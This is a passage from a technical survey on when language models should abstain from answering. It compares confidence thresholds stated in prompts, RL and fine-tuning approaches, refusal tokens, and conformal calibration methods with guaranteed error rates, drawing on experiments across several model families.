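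The division can't be the only obstacle either. The single model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained responded only weakly to the penalty in its prompt, although they used a variant of GRPO that omits the division. Training length may explain part of the difference. Their run lasted 150 steps, compared with almost 600 for RLEC, and the RLEC model's abstention rate at t = 0.9 diverged from its rates at other thresholds only around the middle of training.

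Supervised fine-tuning has been less successful so far. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a model fine-tuned on examples for two thresholds didn't follow other thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds did better but still failed a test fixed in advance.

### Results at different thresholds

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, many of them with evidence missing. The threshold t ranged from 0 to 0.9. The prompt tells the model to give a final answer only if it is at least t confident, and otherwise to write that it is not sure. The prompt doesn't mention points.

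They tested the models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Over the same range, results hardly changed for TruthRL or for a rerun of the method that Wu and colleagues had tried.

By these figures, the model gets about 55 of every 100 questions right and 26 wrong at t = 0.1, and about 41 right and 10 wrong at t = 0.9. The stricter setting avoids 16 wrong answers but loses 14 right ones. Its accuracy of 81% on the questions it answers is still below the 90% threshold, so with the matching penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

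The threshold gives fine-grained control, at least in mathematics. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, He and colleagues raised t in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 replies per problem at each setting. Abstention rose steadily, apart from small fluctuations, and accuracy on answered questions generally met or exceeded t. At low thresholds, the model abstained mostly where it would have been wrong and kept nearly all its right answers. The pattern continued up to t = 0.95, slightly beyond the range used in training. The team didn't test stricter thresholds, such as 0.99.

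A model can also abstain less often at the same threshold when it has more room to reason. He and colleagues trained another version of the 30B model with a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000. It solved 39% of the 2024 AIME problems when it had to answer them all, up from 27%, and it abstained less at t = 0.9 on a separate set of mathematics problems. Abstentions should be able to fall at a fixed threshold, because more reasoning can raise the model's chance of being right.

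### Comparison with RLCR

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR at ten thresholds, t, from 0 to 0.9, applying t as an external cutoff to the RLCR model's reported confidence. The shortfall in the table is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below t, counted as zero where accuracy reached t and averaged over the thresholds. For the score, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. "Ordinary" means training for correctness alone. All the figures pool the questions from the eight sets.

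| Model | Training | Right if it answers everything | Average shortfall (points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary | 58.2% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 64.0% | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

At 4B, RLCR has the best score but also the largest shortfall, larger even than that of ordinary training, because He and colleagues count a model's accuracy as zero at any threshold where it answers nothing. A model that abstains on everything at t = 0.9 therefore gets a shortfall of 90 points at that threshold, which adds 9 points to the average. That is RLCR's entire shortfall, so the 4B model apparently never reported a confidence of 90% and met the target at all the lower thresholds. RLEC's advantage on this measure at 4B is misleading, since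 RLCR's shortfall comes from too much caution at the strictest threshold rather than overconfidence.

At 30B, RLEC leads on both measures. Its higher score comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and two sets of factual questions. RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the other five sets. On AA-Omniscience, one of the factual sets, RLCR's score fell from −0.004 at 4B to −0.173 at 30B, although the larger model could answer more of the questions correctly. Each method had only one training run, so RLEC's lead may partly reflect an unusually overconfident RLCR model.

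The two 30B models also had similar risk-coverage curves, so they were about equally good at choosing which questions to answer. Resetting RLCR's cutoffs with a calibration set might therefore make up much of the difference. But RLCR couldn't reach coverage as low as RLEC's, so RLEC would still be better for an operator who needs very strict settings.

### Factual questions

The 30B RLEC model's pooled shortfall was 0.1 points, but its results on factual questions were very poor. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, accuracy on answered questions averaged 37 points below t for the 30B model and 38 points below for the 4B model. On AA-Omniscience, the shortfalls were 21 and 26 points. The ten thresholds average 45%, so a model that got every answer wrong would fall 45 points short.

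A shortfall of 37 points means that only about 9% of the 30B model's answers on SimpleQA Verified were right, averaged over the thresholds above zero. When it had to answer every question, it got 8.3% right. Raising t therefore did little to separate the facts the model knew from those it didn't, although abstaining still reduced the number of wrong answers.

The training data may be part of the reason. The mathematics problems require reasoning, and the HotpotQA questions come with paragraphs to read, so neither gives the model much practice at judging whether it remembers an isolated fact. He and colleagues suggest better training data as one way to reduce the gap.

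Pooling hides this failure because a surplus on easy questions offsets a shortfall on hard ones. The 4B model with ordinary training had no shortfall on grade-school mathematics only because it got 93% of the problems right and the highest threshold was 90%. An operator who wants to use RLEC for factual questions would need to check the model's accuracy on them separately, because the number in the prompt does not reliably predict it.

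### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, make a trained model adjustable without putting a threshold in the prompt. They add a special token to the start of every reply in the fine-tuning data, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The trained model then begins each reply by predicting one of these tokens, which strongly influences the rest of the reply.

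Software can compare the probability of the refusal token with a cutoff. If the probability is above the cutoff, the software inserts the refusal token and the model then writes a refusal. Otherwise, the software inserts the answer token. Raising this cutoff makes the model refuse less often, whereas raising t makes it abstain more often. The operator can change the cutoff at any time without retraining, but needs control over how the model generates its replies.

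Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline. These include unsafe requests, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person, so many of the refusals are unrelated to uncertainty about an answer. They added about 1,000 similar requests that the model should answer. The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer.

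Without a cutoff, the model with a single refusal token refused 13% of the requests it should have answered. A cutoff of 0.1 raised this to 23% and also increased refusals in all five categories of requests the model should decline. Separate tokens for the five categories gave more precise control. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 for only two categories raised correct refusals from 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other, while mistaken refusals stayed at about 12%. These gains may be somewhat overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the test requests.

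Another experiment, closer to abstention, used questions about events after the model's training data ended, or questions that depended on the current date. Fine-tuning only on refusals of these questions also made the model refuse about 15% of the questions in TriviaQA, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar questions that the model could answer prevented this over-abstention.

In both experiments, the cutoff applies to a token probability that estimates how likely a refusal is, not how likely an answer is to be correct. The training labels depend on the kind of request, regardless of whether the model would answer correctly, and the model that graded the replies had instructions to ignore their accuracy. A model could therefore give the answer token a probability of 95% because the question looks like one that models normally answer, and still get the answer wrong.

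The token is better suited to recognizing faulty questions. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model explains that H. G. Wells wrote the novel when the cutoff is low, but answers "1952" when it is high.

A developer could make the cutoff correspond to t by labeling the training questions according to whether the model answered them correctly, as R-Tuning does. If the token probabilities were then well calibrated, the refusal token's probability would estimate 1 − q, and the software should insert that token whenever its probability is above 1 − t, which is 0.25 for t = 0.75. Jain and colleagues didn't test this version.

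## Conformal abstention: choosing a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

An operator who needs a particular error rate can choose the highest acceptable rate, α, run the model on a calibration set, and apply the least strict external cutoff that keeps errors within that limit. Writing a 90% threshold in the prompt instead doesn't make 90% of the answers right, as the RLEC models' results on factual questions show.

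If a cutoff barely meets the error limit on the calibration set, the error rate on new questions may exceed that limit, because the operator chose the cutoff to fit the calibration data. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, adds a small safety margin to correct for this. The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, however poor, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

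### Scoring answers by agreement

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used the method to decide when Google's Gemini Pro should abstain. The model gives its most likely answer to a question, then ten more answers with some randomness. It then rates how similar each of the ten is to the first, using a separate prompt that contains the question and both answers. The score is the number of extra answers that match the first one, and the software abstains if the score is below the cutoff. A version that takes less compute puts all ten answers in one prompt and has the model estimate how many agree with the first. The score is then the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so it can fall between whole numbers.

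The calibration set also needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. For TriviaQA, where answers are short, the researchers accepted a reply if it contained at least half the words of the reference answer. They checked 100 replies by hand and found no grading mistakes. Many replies are long on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, and the same rule misgraded 13 of 100. For these puzzles, the researchers instead had Gemini rate each reply's similarity to the reference answer out of 10 and used a cutoff of 7, which reduced the mistakes to 4.

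### The calibration rule

The safety margin comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Each of the n calibration questions gets a loss between 0 and 1. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The observed risk is the average loss, and a cutoff is acceptable if

n/(n + 1) × observed risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

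If w wrong answers pass the cutoff, the left side equals (w + 1)/(n + 1). With n = 500 and α = 5%, w + 1 must be at most 25.05, so the operator can lower the cutoff as long as no more than 24 wrong answers pass. The table shows the limit for other calibration sets.

| Calibration questions | Wrong answers allowed at α = 10% | At α = 5% | At α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1 | Always abstain |
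| 100 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 500 | 49 | 24 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 49 | 9 |

With fewer than 99 calibration questions and α = 1%, the term 1/(n + 1) alone is larger than α, so the rule can't certify any cutoff that lets the model answer, even if the model gets every one of those questions right.

The proof treats the new question as one more member of the calibration set. The ideal cutoff is the least strict one at which the model wrongly answers at most a share α of all n + 1 questions. The operator can't calculate it without knowing the answer to the new question. But the extra 1 in w + 1 counts the new question as answered wrongly, so the operator's cutoff is at least as strict as the ideal one.

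The proof then assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 questions is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of getting a wrong answer at the ideal cutoff is at most α. A stricter cutoff can only replace answers with abstentions, so the limit also holds at the operator's cutoff.

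Very small calibration sets can give erratic results. At α = 10%, Gemini with the match-count score abstained on 21% of the Temporal Sequences test questions after calibration on 10 questions, 58% after 15, 14% after 20, and 11% after 3,200. The rule allows no wrong answers with 10 or 15 calibration questions, and a set of 15 is more likely than a set of 10 to contain a mistake with a high score. With 20 questions, the rule allows one wrong answer.

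The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for how much the true error rate varies between them, and recommends about 1,000 calibration examples. With that many examples and α = 10%, the true error rate is usually between 8% and 12%. With 500 calibration questions and α = 5%, the same formula gives the true error rate a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Nearly half the operators who followed the rule would have a true error rate slightly above 5%.

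### Wrong answers among those given

So far, the error rate has been the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions, including those the model declines. A system that answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong therefore meets α = 5%. Someone who receives an answer needs a different error rate, the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' tests, with α = 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, a version of the method that scored answers by their token probabilities got 8.4% of all Temporal Sequences questions wrong and abstained on 21.9%. That met the 10% limit, which applies to all questions, but about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong.

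The conformal rule can't simply use this other error rate, because a stricter cutoff may increase it. Suppose a model's four answers, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and right. If the software lets all four through, 25% are wrong. A cutoff that keeps only the top three raises the error rate to 33%, and one that keeps the top two raises it to 50%. The last step of the proof then fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true risk can exceed α by almost any amount.

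*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes another procedure, which doesn't need the error rate to fall steadily. The operator lists candidate cutoffs before looking at the calibration data, then tests them one by one, starting with the strictest. Each test calculates how likely so few wrong answers would be if the true error rate were above α. If that probability is no higher than a chosen δ, for example 10%, the cutoff passes and the operator tests the next one. The procedure stops at the first failure, and the operator can use any cutoff that passed.

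The procedure can certify a bad cutoff only if it first passes the first bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The true error rate is therefore at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average, and it requires more data. With α = 5%, δ = 10% and an exact binomial test, a cutoff that lets 500 answers through passes only if at most 18 of them are wrong. Even if all the answers are right, a cutoff needs at least 45 of them to pass, or 230 for α = 1%.

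If the strictest cutoff, which is tested first, lets only 20 answers through, it falls short of this minimum and fails. The procedure then stops, even if a looser cutoff would pass easily. To avoid this, the operator can leave out such strict cutoffs in advance, or start at several points on the list and divide δ among them.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two newer methods for limiting the error rate among the answers given. COIN chooses a cutoff using an upper confidence bound on the error rate, while LEC turns the limit into a linear condition. For an error limit of α, one such condition counts each wrong answer as 1 − α, each right answer as −α and each abstention as 0, and requires the average to be at most zero.

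At α = 5%, this condition requires only a score of at least zero at λ = 19, which is looser than applying a threshold of t = 95% to each answer. An operator can estimate the penalty a cutoff implies from the calibration answers just above it. If 60% of them are right, the cutoff suits a penalty of about 1.5.

Other researchers have extended conformal risk control itself. One option is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that cutoff or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can cause many extra abstentions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss. Correcting the average is less strict, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of very large calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which is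 how little the procedure's result depends on any single data point.

### What a poor score costs

The guarantee holds even for a random score, but only because the system abstains more. Suppose a model would get 38% of all questions wrong, as in the earlier ten-question example, and the operator allows wrong answers on 5% of all questions. Ignoring the safety margin, the model could answer about 13% of the questions with a random score, and 38% of those answers would still be wrong. With a perfect score, it would abstain on 33% of the questions, all of which it would have got wrong.

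If the 5% limit applies to the answers given, no cutoff on a random score can meet it, because the error rate stays at 38% at any coverage. Even with a perfect score, the model must withhold answers to at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions, where μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the limit. This is 35% in the example. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) attributes the lower bound to Kotte.

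A real comparison shows the same effect on a smaller scale. On Temporal Sequences at α = 10%, the model had to abstain on 11.2% of questions with the match-count score and 21.9% with the token-probability score. On TriviaQA's short answers, the two scores performed about equally well. Comparing samples can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. If more than a fraction α of all questions get wrong answers with the highest possible score, the model can meet the error limit only by abstaining on every question.

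### A score based on the model's internal representations

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better score. Their method examines the blocks in each layer that, according to earlier research, store much of the model's factual knowledge. It measures how much these blocks contribute to each word's representation, how far they change its direction, and whether the result resembles the representations behind earlier right or wrong answers. A small classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

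The operator sets the coverage, which Xu and colleagues call participation, and the method takes the cutoff that lets that share of the calibration questions through. For new questions, the guarantee is that expected coverage will be at least the target and exceed it by no more than 1/(n + 1). A second guarantee gives a minimum accuracy for the answers:

(share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / (target coverage + 1/(n + 1)).

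If the model would get 60% of all questions right without abstaining, but answers only half of the questions and keeps 75% of its right answers, its minimum accuracy on the questions it answers is close to 90%. The operator can't set this minimum directly because it depends on the coverage and the quality of the score. An operator with a fixed error limit would therefore have to try different coverage levels.

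The accuracy guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that accuracy on the calibration set is the model's true accuracy. With 500 calibration questions, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about two points. An error of that size would change the minimum in the example by three points.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of factual, scientific, commonsense and arithmetic questions, using open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on answered questions was 75.0%, the highest of the methods they compared. This accuracy was measured and is not a guaranteed minimum. At 75.0%, a system loses points on average if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 3. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the new score's AUROC ranged from 71% to 86%. It beat the best existing score by 16 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common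 misconceptions, but by only one point on the commonsense questions.

The score requires access to the model's internals and many graded answers. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to build it and only 10% for calibration. Their grading may also be somewhat generous. A program compared each answer with the reference, and two GPT models then rechecked only the answers it had marked wrong, so any wrong answers it had accepted still counted as correct.

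### Removing single claims from long answers

A model that withholds a whole biography because one date may be wrong also withholds everything it got right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the cutoff to individual claims instead. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims, and scores each claim by counting how many of five alternative answers contain it. The software removes the claims that score below the cutoff, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new answer.

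To set the cutoff, a person marks which claims in each calibration answer are true. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff such that no false claim remains at that cutoff or any stricter one. It then sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate. With 49 calibration answers and α = 20%, it takes the 40th lowest, which removes every false claim from at least 40 of the 49 answers. For a new question, the chance that every remaining claim is true is then at least 80%.

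Mohri and Hashimoto marked by hand the claims in 50 answers from each of three datasets. Before filtering, only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points. On mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth produced a similar gain. The samples were small, and when the researchers repeatedly used half the answers for calibration and the rest for testing, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine points.

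A filtered answer can satisfy the guarantee and still be unhelpful. An empty answer, for example, counts as correct because it contains no false claims. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 listed several people called John Estes and explained that it needed more information to identify the right one. The filtered version describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. That description may be true, but the reader no longer learns that the question was ambiguous.

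Later work tries to keep more of the answer or extend the method to other tasks. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also notes that a valid filter can leave too few claims to be useful. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) adapts conformal guarantees to document summaries. According to that paper, the number of claims that survive depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones and on how many false claims the model makes. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) covers both long answers and multiple-choice questions, but its guarantee still holds only on average over questions.

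Other researchers apply the filter to answers based on retrieved documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets targets of 90% and 95% for questions that require combining several documents, and accepts a claim only if a verifier labels it supported. One run used 60 HotpotQA questions. Even if all 60 were used for calibration, the 95% target would allow at most two answers with an unsupported claim, so a single grading mistake could change the cutoff considerably. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses a small model, GPT-5 nano, to split answers into claims and label each one true or false. The guarantee therefore applies to that model's labels, which may be wrong.

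### Limits of the guarantee

Grading mistakes also weaken guarantees for whole answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the conformal rule to checks of their own grading. For TriviaQA, they found no mistakes in 100 checks, which gives a margin of 1/101, or about one percentage point. For Temporal Sequences, they found four, which gives 5/101, or about five points, so a 5% limit on measured errors guarantees only that the true error rate is at most about 10%. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* raises the same problem for systems that turn questions into database queries, where the reported risk depends on the labels chosen for grading.

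Even with perfect grading, the guaranteed error rate is an average over all questions. If a tenth of the questions are about drug doses, a system could get half of those wrong and everything else right and still meet α = 5%. The 5% limit is therefore not guaranteed for drug-dose questions as a group, or for the next patient who asks one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains that a useful guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

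Error rates can be guaranteed for groups of questions, such as topics. The simplest method is to calibrate a separate cutoff for each topic, but this requires a calibration set for each one. At α = 1%, 20 topics would need at least 1,980 questions in total, and that minimum allows no wrong answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops a group-level method for abstention. For claim filtering, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues (2024) that provides guarantees for subgroups of prompts.

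The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same source as the calibration questions. If they don't, the error rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. A distance of 0.1 could raise a 5% error rate to 15%. Operators rarely know this distance, and it can be large when a cutoff chosen on one dataset is used on another.

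Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in the mix of questions. Suppose 100 of 500 calibration questions are about law, but half of the new questions will be. Each legal calibration question gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. At α = 5%, when the new question is about law, the weights of the wrong answers can add up to at most about 22.6, a total that nine wrong legal answers would nearly reach.

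Reweighting works only if the model's chance of answering each kind of question correctly stays the same. It doesn't help when a law changes or the developer replaces the model, because the old grades no longer apply. The operator then has to run the calibration questions again, check that their reference answers are still correct, and set a new cutoff.

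## A direct comparison of thresholds in the prompt, in the weights and outside the model

Most experiments on abstention test a threshold in only one place, with their own models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. Moon tested thresholds in the prompt, in the weights and outside the model, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The main tests used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of post-training in each of four families (OLMo 3, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3). Moon also checked the results on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

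### One line offering "I abstain"

Moon stated the threshold in the prompt, using the reward wording from Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, and added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows average abstention for the 12 models.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
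| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The limited room to rise above 93% can't fully explain this, because four of the other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

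Naming abstention as a possible reply seems to matter more than the threshold's value. A prompt that invited the reply "I don't know" but gave no threshold produced 55% abstention. Adding a request for a reply of a few words to the rule at t = 0.75 lowered abstention to 9%.

An abstention rate of 91% doesn't show that a model is following a strict threshold, because a model that abstains regardless of the threshold could produce the same rate. The rate also doesn't measure whether the remaining answers are correct. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 88% at t = 0.75, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong. At t = 0.5, the 12 models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7% of the main questions and got 82% of those right, so they probably declined many others that were worth answering.

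A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is failing to follow the thresholds either. If its confidence were below 50% on nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly all of them at all three thresholds. For this to explain the final OLMo 3's results, its confidence would have to be below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. It got 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer them, so such low confidence would be reasonable on average, though not necessarily for each question.

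### Following one question through several thresholds

Moon's monotonicity check doesn't require knowing the model's confidence. The model gets the same question at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. If it follows the rule and its confidence stays fixed, it answers at thresholds up to that confidence and abstains at every higher one. A model that abstains at 0.5 and answers at 0.9 can't be following the rule with any fixed confidence, however badly calibrated.

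Without the "I abstain" line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the three OLMo 3 versions broke it on 30% to 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold may itself have changed the model's confidence. Keeping to the pattern proves little, because a model that always answers also keeps to it. The OLMo 2 versions broke the pattern on fewer than 3% of the questions, but they answered at least 95% of the questions at t = 0.75.

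Another test gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. For each of 50 questions, the prompt showed the question, the model's earlier answer, a stated chance between 20% and 95% that this answer was right, and the threshold t. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that applied the rule would switch from abstaining to answering where the stated chance equaled t. The final OLMo 3 switched at about 55% for t = 0.5, 64% for t = 0.75 and 68% for t = 0.9. The estimated switching point for the final Tulu 3 fell from 11% to 5% as t rose, when it should have risen.

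Moon measured how strongly t affected these choices, on a scale where a sharp switch at the right point scores close to 1. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The result is hard to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the chance stated in the prompt. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and one Tulu 3 version reached 0.51. So some models could partly make the comparison, but not when the prompt included their own answer.

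Two of the other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on the original test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

### A cutoff on recalibrated P(True)

For the external threshold, Moon had the models answer every question and applied the cutoff to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The raw values were far too high. With an error penalty of 3 and a cutoff of 0.75, the models lost an average of 0.4 points per question. Moon therefore fitted a correction on four fifths of the questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every question had a corrected value.

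The table compares this cutoff with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 models. The scores use the error penalty that matches each threshold (1, 3 and 9), so always abstaining scores 0.

| t | Method | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | External cutoff | 46% | 71% | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.03 |
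| 0.75 | External cutoff | 17% | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | External cutoff | 4% | 89% | 0.01 |

At t = 0.5, the cutoff beat the line for all 12 models. Its leads at 0.75 and 0.9 were so small that regrading two or three replies per model would erase them. Perfect selection would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold, so both methods missed most of the possible gain.

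The advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better. When Moon kept only the answers with the highest P(True), matching the number each model had given with the line, 87% to 89% were right, compared with about 85% when the models chose which questions to answer. The difference is within the margin of error.

These results also depend on drawing the calibration questions from the same source as the test questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied a cutoff of 0.75 to PopQA, the software let through 29% of the answers, and only about half of those were right. The score was about −0.26, well below always abstaining, while the "I abstain" line scored about 0.02. Recalibration doesn't change how P(True) ranks answers, so the failure came entirely from a misplaced cutoff. A cutoff calibrated on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, but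 it still clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5.

Choosing a prompt on one dataset and using it on another can also fail. At t = 0.5, the TriviaQA results favored the rule without the "I abstain" line for 10 of the 12 models. On PopQA, the prompts chosen this way scored lower than the transferred cutoff.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Qwen3-14B. They calibrated P(True) on 500 TriviaQA questions and used it on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents. At t = 0.65, the cutoff let through 21% of the answers, and 63% of those were wrong. They also trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 graded examples from TriviaQA. This reduced the share of wrong answers to 46%, but it should be at most 35% if every accepted answer has at least a 65% chance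 of being right.

On TriviaQA itself, the trained judge raised coverage from 20% to 31% and reduced the share of wrong answers from 23% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

The number of graded questions used for calibration also matters. In a separate test with the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon's cutoff scored worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 questions and better when calibrated on 200. Using all 2,540 improved the score only a little more.

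### Training OLMo 3 on stated thresholds

To put the decision in the weights, Moon fine-tuned the final OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, with the threshold t in the prompt. The training reply was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above t, and "I don't know" otherwise. The first run used only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, and a later run used four: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows coverage, with an asterisk where a threshold appeared in training.

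| t | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64%* | 68% |
| 0.4 | Not tested | 54% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 31%* | 27%* | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.7 | Not tested | 7%* | 18% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0%* | 0.1%* | 1% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered 17% of the questions at t = 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it abstained on about 95% of the questions for which the original model had a right answer and a P(True) above the threshold. The training set may have encouraged this, because only 3.3% of its questions called for an answer at t = 0.9. The training examples had a mixture of answers and abstentions at one threshold and almost only abstentions at the other, which gave the model little basis for learning how to respond at thresholds in between.

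How often the model answered also depended on the wording of the prompt. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to about 94%. When the prompt stated a penalty instead of a percentage, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions, and raising the penalty from 1 to 4 did not reduce that share.

Moon also trained a version of OLMo 3 on another model's labels, and that version chose which questions to answer about as well as the one trained on OLMo 3's own labels. The tuning therefore seems to have taught OLMo 3 which questions are generally hard, rather than which ones it could answer itself.

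Training on four thresholds fixed part of this. Coverage now fell steadily as t rose, apart from a negligible difference near zero, and the share of questions that broke the monotonic pattern dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model did better than always abstaining at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training, but not at 0.75. Moon trained this version only once, and used 50% more examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

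The model failed a test that Moon had set before the run. At each unseen threshold, its decisions had to match those of the external cutoff at that threshold better than those at the neighboring trained thresholds, and they never did. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the model was more cautious than the cutoff it had learned from, so its coverage at 0.6 was close to the cutoff's at 0.7. Its sensitivity to wording is a worse problem for an operator, and the request for a short reply still raised coverage at t = 0.75 to 93%.

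The external cutoff scored higher than both tuned models at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, but at 0.9 it scored slightly lower than always abstaining. Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state its confidence, with P(True) as the target. In two of the three runs, the resulting model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers, so no cutoff could usefully separate them.

Qwen2.5-7B responded better than OLMo 3 to the same training. After tuning on two thresholds, it scored 0.088 at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before tuning, and training on its own labels worked better than training on another model's. Its training set was more balanced, with 29% of the questions calling for an answer at t = 0.9. Confidence training also worked, and the model scored 0.074 when a cutoff of 0.75 was applied to the resulting numbers. These results come from one run of each kind, tested on 500 questions,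 but they suggest that the failure on OLMo 3 wasn't inherent to the approach.

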